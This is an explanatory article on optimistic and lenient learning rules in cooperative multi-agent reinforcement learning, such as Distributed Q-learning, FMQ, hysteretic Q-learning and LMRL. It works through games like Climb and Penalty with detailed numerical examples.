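# Optimism and Leniency in Multi-Agent Learning

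## Why do agents that learn together settle for less than they could get?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots carrying a load together, learn at once in the same environment, and each one's reward depends on what the others do. Early on, while all the agents are still experimenting, a good choice can bring a bad result because a partner chose badly, and an agent that judges the choice by that result will drop it. To counter this, optimistic learning rules give good results more weight than bad ones. Lenient rules ignore many bad results at the start, when partners' mistakes are common, and fewer later.

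Much of the theory concerns a simple case, the repeated game. Two or more agents simultaneously choose actions, which together form a joint action, then each receives a reward and they play the same game again. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines a cooperative game as one in which all agents receive the same reward for each joint action. A joint action is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could get more by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. The best joint action in a cooperative game is always a Nash equilibrium, but inferior ones can be too, and agents that reach an inferior equilibrium have no individual reason to change their actions.

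Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished two kinds of learner. An independent learner sees its own actions and rewards but not what the other agents did. A joint-action learner also sees the others' actions and keeps a separate estimate for every combination, which requires far more storage. In an example from Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, seven agents have six actions each. Independent learners then store 42 estimates in total for each situation, while a table of joint actions has 6⁷ entries, or 279,936. In many robotic tasks, agents also cannot reliably observe one another's actions. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that decentralized learning is the only option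 when agents must learn while operating, with no shared training phase beforehand.

### Estimating and choosing

The standard rule for such an agent is Q-learning. The agent keeps a value, or Q-value, for each of its actions: a running estimate of how much reward the action brings. In a repeated game with only one situation, the rule that Claus and Boutilier studied is short. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent sets

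Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)]

where α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1 and the value stands at 0, a reward of −30 takes it to −3, and a reward of 11 in the next round brings it back up to −1.6. Good and bad surprises count alike. With a small learning rate and a partner whose habits do not change, the value therefore settles close to the average reward that the action earns against that partner.

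The agent also needs a way of turning values into choices, and it cannot always take the action that looks best, or it would never learn about the others. Under epsilon-greedy choice it takes the best-looking action most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. Boltzmann choice is more graded. The agent picks action a with probability

P(a) = e^(Q(a)/T) / Σ_b e^(Q(b)/T)

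where the sum runs over all its actions and T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and a low one concentrates it on the action with the highest value. Usually T starts high and falls as learning proceeds, so that the agent explores first and exploits later.

### The Climb game

Claus and Boutilier devised a small cooperative game, which later authors call Climb, in which this procedure fails. Each of two agents chooses one of three actions, and both receive the number in the cell where their choices meet.

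| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a, a), worth 11. A second Nash equilibrium, (b, b), is worth 7. If one agent plays a and the other plays b, both lose 30.

At the start of learning, when the temperature is high, each agent in effect faces a partner that chooses at random. Agent 1's action a then averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or −6.33, while b averages −5.67 and c averages 1.67. Ranking the actions by the best reward each can bring reverses the order, with 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c. Agent 2's averages differ a little because the matrix is not symmetrical (−6.33, −7.67 and 3.67), but c also has the highest average for Agent 2.

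As the temperature falls, the agents' choices follow this ranking more closely. With agent 1's values at those averages, Boltzmann choice picks c in 35% of rounds at a temperature of 100, hardly more than chance, and in 96% at a temperature of 2. Agent 2 shifts towards c for the same reason. Each agent's preference for c then reinforces the other's, because a can't earn 11 when the partner plays c. If agent 2 splits its other choices evenly between b and c, it must play a in more than 61% of rounds before a's average overtakes c's for agent 1.

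Claus and Boutilier's simulated learners began at (c, c), for a reward of 5, but moved away because (c, c) is not an equilibrium. When agent 2 plays c, agent 1 can get 6 by switching to b. Agent 2 then does better by also switching to b, and the pair stayed at (b, b), for a reward of 7. To get from 7 to 11, one agent would have to try action a while the other played b, for a reward of −30. Action a becomes the better reply only if the partner already plays it in nearly half of the rounds. Claus and Boutilier proved that, with suitably decreasing exploration and learning rates, such learners almost surely end at an equilibrium, but the proof does not guarantee which one.

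Even with the exploration schedule that suited plain Q-learning best, Matignon and colleagues found that only 16% of 500 trials ended at Climb's best joint action. The difficulty is in reaching that joint action rather than staying there. Once agent 2 has settled on a, agent 1 averages about 9.3 by playing a, far more than with any other action, even if agent 2 still explores in one round out of ten.

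Observing the partner's actions does not help much by itself. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners correctly valued (a, a) at 11, but they chose actions by weighting the value of each joint action by how often the partner had played its part in the past. This gave them nearly the same averages that independent learners compute implicitly. Both kinds of learner settle for less because they average over the partner's early play.

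### Relative overgeneralization

Relative overgeneralization is the pull towards a worse joint action whose parts do tolerably well whatever the partner does. The term comes from cooperative coevolution, in which a programmer splits a problem into parts and breeds a separate population of candidate solutions for each part, scoring a candidate by how well it does together with members of the other populations. Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, found that such systems drift towards regions where many candidates do well with whatever partners they happen to meet, and he gave this behaviour its name. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes the candidates that win when scores are averaged over partners as "jacks-of-all-trades". In Wiegand's analysis the drift persists with infinite populations, perfect information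 and no noise, so bad luck in sampling does not explain it.

Agents can settle for less even without severe penalties. Wei and Luke illustrate this with a game that has no negative rewards. The reward is 10 for (a, a), 0 when only one agent plays a, 5 for (b, b), 7 for (c, c), and 6 when one agent plays b and the other plays c. With a partner that chooses at random, a averages 3.33, b 3.67 and c 4.33, so agents that judge actions by their average reward move toward (c, c). Agents that judged each action by the highest reward it had ever brought would rank a first with 10, c second with 7 and b last with 6.

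The same problem occurs in games with many actions when the rewards form a broad hill beside a higher but narrower peak. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) use a game in which each agent picks a number between 0 and 64. The broad hill has a maximum reward of 950, and the narrow peak has a maximum of 1,050. If the partner's number is off by 8, the reward falls to about 942 on the hill but to 900 on the peak, so the agent does better by aiming for the hill.

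If the partner were always going to miss by that much, the lower summit would be the right choice. Panait and colleagues note that relative overgeneralization trades the best result for robustness, and that some problems call for robustness. In Climb, too, action c is the correct answer to a partner that will always choose at random. It is a mistake only because the partner is learning and will soon give up most of the actions that made action a look terrible.

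### Other reasons why teams fail

Agents can also miscoordinate, which means that they aim at different joint actions that are equally good. The standard example is Claus and Boutilier's Penalty game, here with a penalty of −10:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | −10 | 0 | 10 |

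In the Penalty game, (a, a) and (c, c) both give a reward of 10, and an agent that knows this still does not know which one its partner is aiming for. Judging each action by its best reward, which would solve Climb, doesn't help here because a and c tie. The Penalty game also contains some relative overgeneralization, since against a random partner a and c average 0 and the safe action b averages 0.67, and a harsher penalty widens the gap. Without the safe action, agents often coordinate through ordinary exploration. In a game with two actions, where matching choices earn 10 and others earn 0, Claus and Boutilier's independent learners coordinated within about 50 rounds, reaching each of the two solutions in roughly half of the trials.

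Noise in the game itself is a separate trouble. The researchers Kapetanakis and Kudenko made two noisy versions of Climb, in which a joint action can pay either of two amounts with equal probability. The partially stochastic version changes one cell: (b, b) pays 14 or 0. In the fully stochastic version every cell varies:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | a | b | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **a** | 10 or 12 | 5 or −65 | 8 or −8 |
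| **b** | 5 or −65 | 14 or 0 | 12 or 0 |
| **c** | 5 or −5 | 5 or −5 | 10 or 0 |

Each cell has the same average reward as in Climb, so (a, a) is still the best joint action and a learner that goes by averages still prefers c. But the highest rewards have moved. The comparison for agent 1 is as follows.

| Action | Average against a random partner, all versions | Best reward, Climb | Best reward, partially stochastic | Best reward, fully stochastic |
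|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **a** | −6.33 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| **b** | −5.67 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| **c** | 1.67 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

An agent that judges each action by the best reward it has seen now chooses b, because of a reward of 14 that arrives only half the time. This maximum hides the randomness in the game's rewards, but an average can make a good action look bad because of the partner's choices. The agent can't tell from a single low reward whether its partner or chance caused it.

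Agents also have to cope with partners that change. The proof that Q-learning finds the true values for a single agent assumes an environment that stays the same. When others are learning too, each agent faces what *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes as a moving target. An estimate that was accurate a hundred rounds ago is out of date because the partners have since changed their behavior. Relative overgeneralization can happen without such change, since the figure of −6.33 for action a is exactly right for a partner that always chooses at random. But when the partner does improve, the error lasts because the agent's average still includes rewards from before the improvement.

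Exploration adds disturbance even when every agent has settled on a policy. Matignon and colleagues observe that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them explores in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 10%, this chance is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten.

Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, combined much of this into a single account of Q-learning teams. They named three causes of failure: an agent does not learn its best reply to the others, it faces several equally good joint actions, or it suffers from action shadowing. In action shadowing, one individual action looks better than another although the other belongs to a better joint action. They traced this to agents recording each reward under their own action alone, although the reward depends on the joint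 action. Rewards of 11, −30 and 0 are therefore all recorded under the same action. They proved that the team behaves optimally if none of the three causes is present. Wei and Luke treat relative overgeneralization as an especially troublesome case of action shadowing, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, still treat it as the main obstacle for their new optimistic method.

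### When the partner has its own interests

Fulda and Ventura used the word "cooperative" more loosely than Wei and Luke. For them it was enough that all agents agree on which joint action is best, even if they receive different rewards elsewhere. The stag hunt is a game of that kind. Two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them, and hare, which either can catch alone. In Bloembergen and colleagues' version the rewards are 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 1 for hunting stag alone. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 leaves the strategic situation unchanged and gives simpler numbers. Agent 1's reward comes first in each cell:

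| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | stag | hare |
|---|---:|---:|
| **stag** | 1, 1 | 0, ⅔ |
| **hare** | ⅔, 0 | ⅔, ⅔ |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and another for both to hunt hare. Against a partner who chooses at random, hunting stag earns an average of ½ and hunting hare an average of ⅔. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than two-thirds of the time.

In the stag hunt, two actions are enough to pull both agents towards the worse outcome. Wei and Luke say that relative overgeneralization needs at least three actions per agent, and this is true for two agents with identical rewards. Let (a, a) be the best joint action, and let r(a, b) be the shared reward when agent 1 plays a and agent 2 plays b. If agent 2 plays at random, agent 1 does better on average with b only if r(b, a) + r(b, b) exceeds r(a, a) + r(a, b). Likewise, agent 2 does better with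 b only if r(a, b) + r(b, b) exceeds r(a, a) + r(b, a). Adding the two conditions and cancelling leaves r(b, b) greater than r(a, a), which is impossible because (a, a) is the best joint action. In the stag hunt the terms do not cancel, because an agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing while its partner gets a hare.

The prisoner's dilemma goes one step further, and the agents no longer agree on which joint action is best:

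| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | cooperate | defect |
|---|---:|---:|
| **cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. But an agent gets more by defecting whatever its partner does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. This game and the stag hunt are both social dilemmas, in which individual fears or incentives pull agents away from an outcome that would be better for all. A stag hunter gets 0 if its partner chases a hare by mistake, and a cooperator gets 0 if its partner defects to get 5. An independent learner sees only the 0, so it can't tell these cases apart without knowing what its partner did and why.

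## How does an optimistic learner weigh good and bad results?

Ordinary Q-learning gives equal weight to results that are better or worse than expected. An optimistic learner gives more weight to the better ones, either when it updates its values or when it uses them to choose an action. The early designs differ mainly in how much weight they still give to worse results, and this determines how well they perform in games with noisy rewards.

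The word "optimism" has other meanings elsewhere in machine learning. A single learner may start with value estimates far above anything it could receive, so that untried actions look better than those it has tried. It may also add a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, which researchers call "optimism in the face of uncertainty". Both methods make the learner explore, and their effect fades as it gathers evidence, whether good or bad. Optimistic gradient methods, which are used to find equilibria in games, adjust a strategy by predicting the next gradient, usually by assuming it will resemble the last one. None of these methods gives good rewards more weight than bad ones.

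### Keeping only the best result

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, took optimism to its limit. In their method, Distributed Q-learning, each agent assumes that its partners will learn to play their best parts, so it treats a low reward as a sign that they haven't done so yet. In a repeated game, the agent simply remembers the highest reward that each action has ever brought:

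Q(a) ← max{Q(a), r}

A separate rule governs the agent's policy, meaning the action it takes when not exploring. The agent keeps its policy until another action has a strictly higher value, then switches to the action with the highest value, picking at random if several tie.

The rows below show a possible run on Climb, limited to rounds in which something new happens. Both agents start with values of 0 and a policy of c.

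| Joint action | Reward | Agent 1's values for a, b, c | Agent 2's values for a, b, c | Policies afterwards |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| (c, c) | 5 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | c and c |
| (b, c) | 6 | 0, 6, 5 | 0, 0, 6 | b and c |
| (b, b) | 7 | 0, 7, 5 | 0, 7, 6 | b and b |
| (a, b) | −30 | 0, 7, 5 | 0, 7, 6 | b and b |
| (a, a) | 11 | 11, 7, 5 | 11, 7, 6 | a and a |

The reward of −30 has no lasting effect on the agents' values. The policies in the last column also always match the joint action that has brought the highest reward so far. This holds beyond the example because all agents receive the same reward, so a new highest reward is the highest that each of them has received. Each agent then values the action it has just played above all its others, and adopts that action as its policy if it hadn't already. Once the agents have tried the best joint action, their policies stay with it.

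The same argument explains why Distributed Q-learning doesn't miscoordinate. In the Penalty game, if (a, a) is the first joint action to yield 10, both agents adopt a. A later 10 from (c, c) only equals the highest reward each has seen, so neither agent switches.

The agents still have to find the best joint action. If both have settled on b and each picks a random action in one round out of ten, each plays a in one round out of 30, and they play it together once in 900 rounds on average. Each additional agent that had to find its part by chance in the same round would multiply the wait by 30.

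Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the method finds an optimal joint policy in games with several states as well. In these games, a joint action brings a reward and also affects which state the agents face next. An agent therefore values an action by its reward plus the best value available afterwards:

Q(s, a) ← max{Q(s, a), r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)}

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The proof covers games in which all agents share the same reward and see the full state, and a given joint action in a given state always has the same result. Every agent must follow the rule, and together they must keep trying every joint action in every state. Their starting values must also be low enough, because the rule cannot lower a value that starts above the true one. The idea of taking maxima is still in use. *Mitigating Relative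 Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a neural method that updates on the most promising of several possible next states.

Distributed Q-learning needs the ban on randomness. In partially stochastic Climb, once (b, b) yields 14, no other joint action can beat that reward, so both agents stay with b permanently, although (b, b) averages only 7. When Matignon and colleagues tested the algorithm on this game for their 2012 survey, only 7% of trials ended at (a, a), presumably those in which the 14 never came up. In a game with several states, a lucky transition can mislead the agents in the same way.

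Guarantees for noisy games exist, but they require different methods. In a 2004 method from the inventors of Distributed Q-learning, each agent keeps a list of values for every action, and all agents independently select the same position in their lists. Each position then stands for one joint action, even though no agent knows what the others are playing. Matignon and colleagues accept the proof of convergence but consider the method impractical in large games, because the lists grow with the number of joint actions. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, prove convergence to optimal team policies for independent learners that see the full state. Their agents evaluate policies on a fast timescale and search among policies on a slower one, so the noise can average out before their partners change their behavior.

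### Counting how often the best result comes

Another response to noise is to ask how often an action earns its best reward. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, left the ordinary Q-learning update alone and put the optimism into the choice of action. Their heuristic, Frequency Maximum Q-value or FMQ, evaluates an action as

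E(a) = Q(a) + w · F(a) · R_max(a)

where R_max(a) is the highest reward that the action has brought so far, F(a) is the fraction of its tries that brought this reward, and w is a weight. The agent then makes a Boltzmann choice with these evaluations in place of the values. Sullivan, Panait and colleagues (2005), in *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?*, set w to 10.

Against a random partner in Climb, each of agent 1's actions earns its best reward a third of the time. Action a averages −6.33, but it gets a bonus of 10 × ⅓ × 11, or 36.67, which brings its evaluation to 30.3. The same calculation for the other actions and for the noisy versions of the game gives these evaluations:

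| Agent 1's action | Climb | Partially stochastic Climb | Fully stochastic Climb |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **a** | 30.3 | 30.3 | 13.7 |
| **b** | 17.7 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| **c** | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

In Climb, agent 1 ranks a above c for any weight above 4, and agent 2 does so for any weight above 6. Partially stochastic Climb doubles b's best reward from 7 to 14 but halves how often it occurs, so b's bonus stays the same and a still ranks first.

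The heuristic fails in fully stochastic Climb because the best reward for action a now depends on chance. Action a can earn 12, but with a random partner it does so only one time in six, so the heuristic ranks it last. The ranking is wrong even for pairs of agents that have settled on a joint action. Agents at (a, a) evaluate a at 11 + 10 × ½ × 12, or 71, while agents at (b, b) evaluate b at 7 + 10 × ½ × 14, or 77.

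The bonus also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Subtracting 20 from every reward in partially stochastic Climb does not change what the agents should do. But a settled pair would then evaluate a at −99 and b at −43, because when an action's maximum reward is negative, receiving it often lowers the action's evaluation.

FMQ is also sensitive to timing. Sullivan and colleagues note that when two FMQ agents miscoordinate, they lose reward and also lower F for the actions they chose, which makes them less likely to repeat those actions. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2008), in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, found that FMQ gives little weight to a high reward discovered late. If agent 1 first earns 11 on its hundredth try of a, F(a) is 1/100 and the bonus is only 1.1. FMQ therefore needs a long period of nearly random play and a well-chosen schedule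 for lowering the temperature. With a constant 10% exploration rate, it reached Climb's best joint action in only 23% of trials.

Their repair was to set F(a) to 1 whenever action a brings a new best reward. After that, F(a) moves a small step towards 1 each time the best reward recurs and a small step towards 0 each time it doesn't. They also replaced the weighted bonus with a blend:

E(a) = [1 − F(a)] · Q(a) + F(a) · R_max(a)

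When both agents first earn 11 with a, each evaluates a at 11 and adopts it, and F(a) stays close to 1 as long as both keep choosing a. If they earn 14 at (b, b), they also adopt b at first. But F(b) then falls to about ½, and the evaluation of b settles at 10.5, halfway between the average of 7 and the maximum of 14 and just below the 11 for a. The evaluation no longer uses the weight w, and adding a constant to all rewards no longer changes the ranking.

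This version works only in repeated games. *Coordination of independent learners in cooperative Markov games* introduces SOoN ("Swing between Optimistic or Neutral"), an algorithm that extends the idea to games with several states. A SOoN agent keeps both an optimistic value, as in Distributed Q-learning, and an ordinary average, and values each action somewhere between the two. It starts by assuming that nothing is random. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat write in *SOaN* that the agent then estimates how likely its optimistic expectations are to come true, and moves towards the average if they often fail. Wei and Luke explain that it tracks two frequencies. One works like F in FMQ, and the other handles states that offer a high reward now but lead to poor ones later. In a game without noise, SOoN agents that coordinate can stay optimistic indefinitely. SOoN's inventors consider it easier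 to tune than its rivals, but Hu, Chen and colleagues complain in *Explicitly Coordinated Policy Iteration* that methods which mix optimistic and average rewards need tedious tuning. Wei and Luke had to change SOoN's default settings for nine of their twelve test games.

### Learning more slowly from bad results

Hysteretic Q-learning needs no record of maxima or frequencies. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2007), in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, gave each agent two learning rates, α for good surprises and a smaller β for bad ones:

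Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)] if r ≥ Q(a)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β [r − Q(a)] if r < Q(a)

In the experiments with Climb, α was 0.1 and β was 0.01. With these settings, a reward of −30 lowers a value of 0 to −0.3, and a reward of 11 in the next round raises it to 0.83. The same two rewards would take an ordinary learner's value from 0 to −1.6. Setting β equal to α gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting β to 0 keeps values from ever falling.

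Matignon and colleagues kept β above 0 because agents that ignore all penalties can't notice that their actions don't match. Distributed Q-learning without its special policy rule matched actions in only about half of their trials of the Penalty game. Suppose each agent values both a and c at 10, and agent 1 plays a while agent 2 plays c. After a penalty of −10, a hysteretic agent lowers the value of the action it just played to 9.8, which breaks the tie. Both agents may then switch at the same time, so their actions still don't match. Wei and Luke attribute hysteretic learning's success in such games partly to random exploration, which lets one agent switch actions while the other keeps its own.

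It is possible to work out where a hysteretic value ends up. Suppose that the partner's habits never change and that both learning rates are small. The value then stops drifting when the upward and downward pushes balance:

α · E[max(r − Q, 0)] = β · E[max(Q − r, 0)]

where E stands for the average over the partner's choices and any noise in the rewards. As Q rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so there is only one such point. The condition makes Q a weighted average of the rewards, in which each reward below Q counts only β/α times as much as one above it. Statisticians call this quantity an expectile.

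Take agent 1 in Climb, with a random partner and β/α = 0.1. For action a, only the 11 lies above the settled value, and the other two rewards count a tenth:

Q(a) = (11 + 0.1 × (−30) + 0.1 × 0) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 8 / 1.2 ≈ 6.67

For b, the value settles at (7 + 6 − 3) / 2.1, or 4.76, with both 7 and 6 above it. For c, it settles at 5 / 1.2, or 4.17. The best action, a, now ranks first, whereas it ranks last under plain averages. Agent 2's values settle at 6.67 for a, 3.33 for b and 5.42 for c, so it also prefers a.

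Hysteretic agents also need much less cooperation from their partners. If agent 2 again splits its other choices evenly, a hysteretic agent 1 with β/α = 0.1 comes to prefer a to c once agent 2 plays a in about 22% of rounds, compared with 61% for an ordinary learner.

The same mechanism matters in tasks with several steps. Matignon and colleagues had two simulated predators hunt a prey on a grid. To capture it, one must move onto the prey while the other stays beside it in support. Each predator gets 37.5 for a capture and −25 if one of them moves in without support. If support comes a third of the time, moving in brings an average of −4.17, and an ordinary learner may prefer to wait. For an optimistic learner with β/α = 0.1, the estimated value of moving in settles at about 27, ignoring later rewards, so the predator keeps trying.

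### Why no fixed ratio is right

A hysteretic agent gives less weight to low rewards whether they result from a partner's mistakes or from noise in the game. If its partner always plays b in partially stochastic Climb, the agent receives 14 or 0 with equal probability, and its value for b settles at 14 / (1 + β/α). When β/α is 0.1, this value is 12.7, well above the true average of 7 and above the reward of 11 for the best joint action. A small β also makes the agent slow to correct an overestimate. When β is 0.01, halving the overestimate takes 69 low rewards, compared with 7 when β is 0.1.

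Raising β reduces the overestimate but makes the agent avoid actions that risk penalties again. The table shows both effects. The first three columns of values are for agent 1 in Climb with a random partner, and the last column is for the noisy joint action (b, b) once the partner has settled on b.

| β/α | a | b | c | b, when (b, b) pays 14 or 0 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 11.00 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 14.00 |
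| 0.01 | 10.49 | 6.63 | 4.90 | 13.86 |
| 0.1 | 6.67 | 4.76 | 4.17 | 12.73 |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 3.18 | 3.57 | 11.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.74 | 3.13 | 10.77 |
| 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | 7.00 |

Partially stochastic Climb changes only the (b, b) cell, so the values for a and c apply there too. With a random partner, agent 1's value for a settles at (11 − 30β/α) / (1 + 2β/α) as long as it is positive, and its value for c settles at 5 / (1 + 2β/α). Agent 1 therefore ranks a above c only if β/α is below 0.2. For agent 2, which earns more from c, the ratio must be below 1/7, or about 0.14. But a learner values the noisy (b, b) at 14 / (1 + β/α), which is below the 11 of (a, a) only if β/α is above 3/11, or about 0.27, so no fixed ratio meets both conditions.

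This is a fixed-point calculation, not a simulation, and it assumes a partner that either chooses at random forever or has already settled. Real partners move gradually from random choices to a settled one, and exploration may bring a pair to (a, a) before the noise misleads them. In Matignon and colleagues' survey, hysteretic agents with a carefully tuned exploration schedule still reached the best joint action in 82% of trials of partially stochastic Climb, but the conflict makes success depend on such tuning.

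The two conditions apply at different times, however, because an agent needs a low ratio while its partner is still choosing almost at random and a higher one once the partner has settled. It could start with β/α close to 0 and let the ratio rise to 1. If a lucky 14 led both agents to choose b early on, the value of b would later fall towards 7, and an agent that still valued a at nearly 11 would go back to a. Lenient learners reduce their optimism in a similar way, using a temperature that falls each time they choose an action.

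## How does a lenient learner decide which bad results to ignore?

A lenient learner can't tell whether a low reward came from a partner's mistake, so it decides at random whether to ignore it. If it has seldom chosen an action, it ignores nearly every reward below its current estimate for that action. The more often it has chosen the action, the more likely it is to accept such a reward and lower the estimate. The rule grew out of cooperative coevolution, where a program can try one action with several partners before scoring it.

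### Many partners early, few later

Palmer (2019), in *Independent Learning Approaches*, traces lenient learning to Potter and De Jong's work on cooperative coevolution in the 1990s. Scoring a candidate by its average result with several partners leads to relative overgeneralization. According to *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, the remedy is to score each candidate by its best result instead.

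With ten partners, the learner ignores nine results out of ten. Panait and colleagues considered this a constant level of leniency. In the 2005 version of their report, they argued for varying the level by using many partners early in learning and few later.

Their argument concerns what they call a projection. The rewards in a two-agent game form a landscape over both agents' choices, but each agent sees only how rewards vary with its own choice. Ideally, it would see

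g(x) = max_y f(x, y)

where f(x, y) is the shared reward when it plays x and its partner plays y. In the game with numbers from 0 to 64, the broad hill has its top where both agents pick 16, and the narrow peak where both pick 48. The ideal projection therefore gives 950 for 16 and 1,050 for 48. But if the partner picks at random, 16 averages about 877 and 48 only about 846, so an agent that goes by averages prefers the hill. With only a few samples, the averages are also noisy.

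Taking the maximum of several samples works better, provided at least one sampled partner lands near the peak. When the agent plays 48 and the partner's number is within about 6.5 of 48, the reward exceeds 950, which is higher than any reward on the hill. A random partner comes that close about 20% of the time. Later in learning, the partner's choices cluster, and Panait and colleagues represented this with a normal distribution around one of the two summits. The table gives the chance that at least one sampled partner is close enough, using a standard deviation of 5 for the clusters.

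| Partner's choices | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 20% | 68% | 99% |
| Clustered around 48 | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Clustered around 16 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Extra samples make a large difference while the partner is choosing at random. Once it has settled near the peak, a few samples are enough. If it has settled on the hill, even 20 samples have less than one chance in 200,000 of revealing the peak, so the learner has to take many samples before the partner settles.

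Testing each candidate with more partners also leaves fewer generations for learning. Panait and colleagues allowed each run 17,600 rewards, enough for about 110 generations with five partners per candidate. By the same count, ten partners allow only 55 generations, while ten partners for the first five generations and two after that allow 255. On the game with two summits, the schedule that dropped from ten partners to two averaged a reward of 1,047 over 250 runs, compared with 960 for one partner throughout and 1,042 for ten throughout.

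The same schedule beat every fixed number of partners on two other test functions, and all but one on a third. On a fourth, which has many small peaks around the best one, the methods did not differ significantly, even with 1,000 runs each. Panait and colleagues call the schedule ad hoc, so its particular numbers matter little, but the results favour reducing the number of partners. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, Panait, Wiegand and Luke found that a preset bias towards ideal partners was quite sensitive to the problem's properties.

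### LMRL

An independent learner can't line up twenty partners and compare them, because each round gives it one reward from whatever its partner happens to do. It could collect several rewards for an action and update only on the highest, which is how the formal model of leniency works. Panait and colleagues describe the idea in those terms, but their algorithm for repeated games, Lenient Multiagent Reinforcement Learning or LMRL, decides about each reward as it arrives. They presented it in 2006 and published the extended report in 2013. With their settings, it works as follows:

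1. The agent starts each action's value at a random number between 0 and 0.001, and gives each action its own temperature T of 500.
2. In each round, it makes a Boltzmann choice using the lowest temperature among its actions, plus a tiny constant.
3. It plays the chosen action, receives reward r and multiplies that action's temperature by 0.995.
4. If r is at least as high as the action's value, it updates the value. If r is lower, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and updates only if the number is below 0.01 + 2.5^(−2T).
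5. To update, it sets Q(a) ← 0.95 Q(a) + 0.05 r. Otherwise it leaves the value alone.

After n uses, an action's temperature is 500 × 0.995ⁿ. This cooling hardly affects leniency for a long time. After about 780 uses, the temperature is 10 and the chance of accepting a low reward is still 1%. After about 1,100 uses, the temperature is 2 and the chance is below 4%. The temperature reaches 1 after about 1,240 uses, when the chance is 0.01 + 2.5^(−2), or 17%. Another 140 uses halve the temperature and raise the chance to 41%, and by 1,700 uses it is 84%. The runs lasted 7,500 rounds, so an agent that divided its choices evenly among three actions would bring them all to a temperature of 1 about halfway through.

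Because each action has its own temperature, the agent can become strict about an action it has tried often while staying lenient about one it has rarely tried. When choosing among actions, however, an LMRL agent uses only the lowest of these temperatures, so taking one action often makes it explore less overall.

Panait and colleagues describe the constant 0.01 in their text as a small chance of ignoring low rewards at all times, but their pseudocode adds it to the chance of accepting them. With the pseudocode, even the most lenient agent accepts one low reward in a hundred, and an agent whose temperature is close to 0 accepts them all. If the rule followed the text instead, an agent would keep ignoring one in a hundred forever. The figures here follow the pseudocode.

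LMRL is closely related to hysteretic Q-learning. Accepting low rewards with probability p lowers a value, on average, as much as accepting all of them at p times the usual learning rate. An LMRL value therefore changes, on average, like a hysteretic value whose ratio β/α rises from 0.01 to 1. In partially stochastic Climb, the ratio needed to be below 1/7 early on and above 3/11 later. LMRL's equivalent ratio rises from 1/7 to 3/11 between roughly the 1,220th and the 1,300th use of an action.

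Lenient and hysteretic learners resemble each other only on average. If an LMRL agent values an action at 10 and accepts a reward of −30, the value drops to 8 in one update. A hysteretic agent with the same learning rate for rewards above its estimate and a β/α of 0.01 would lower it to 9.98. Lenient values therefore fall in larger but less frequent steps, and the result of a run depends more on which low rewards the agent happens to accept.

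### LMRL2

Wei and Luke revised the algorithm in 2016 as LMRL2. The agent still always updates on a reward at least as high as its estimate, now with a learning rate of 0.1, and still multiplies an action's temperature by 0.995 at each use. But temperatures start at 50, and the chance of accepting a lower reward is

1 − e^(−1/(θT))

where θ is a number that the user sets. With θ = 1, the chance is about 2% at the starting temperature of 50. It reaches 39% at a temperature of 2, after about 640 uses.

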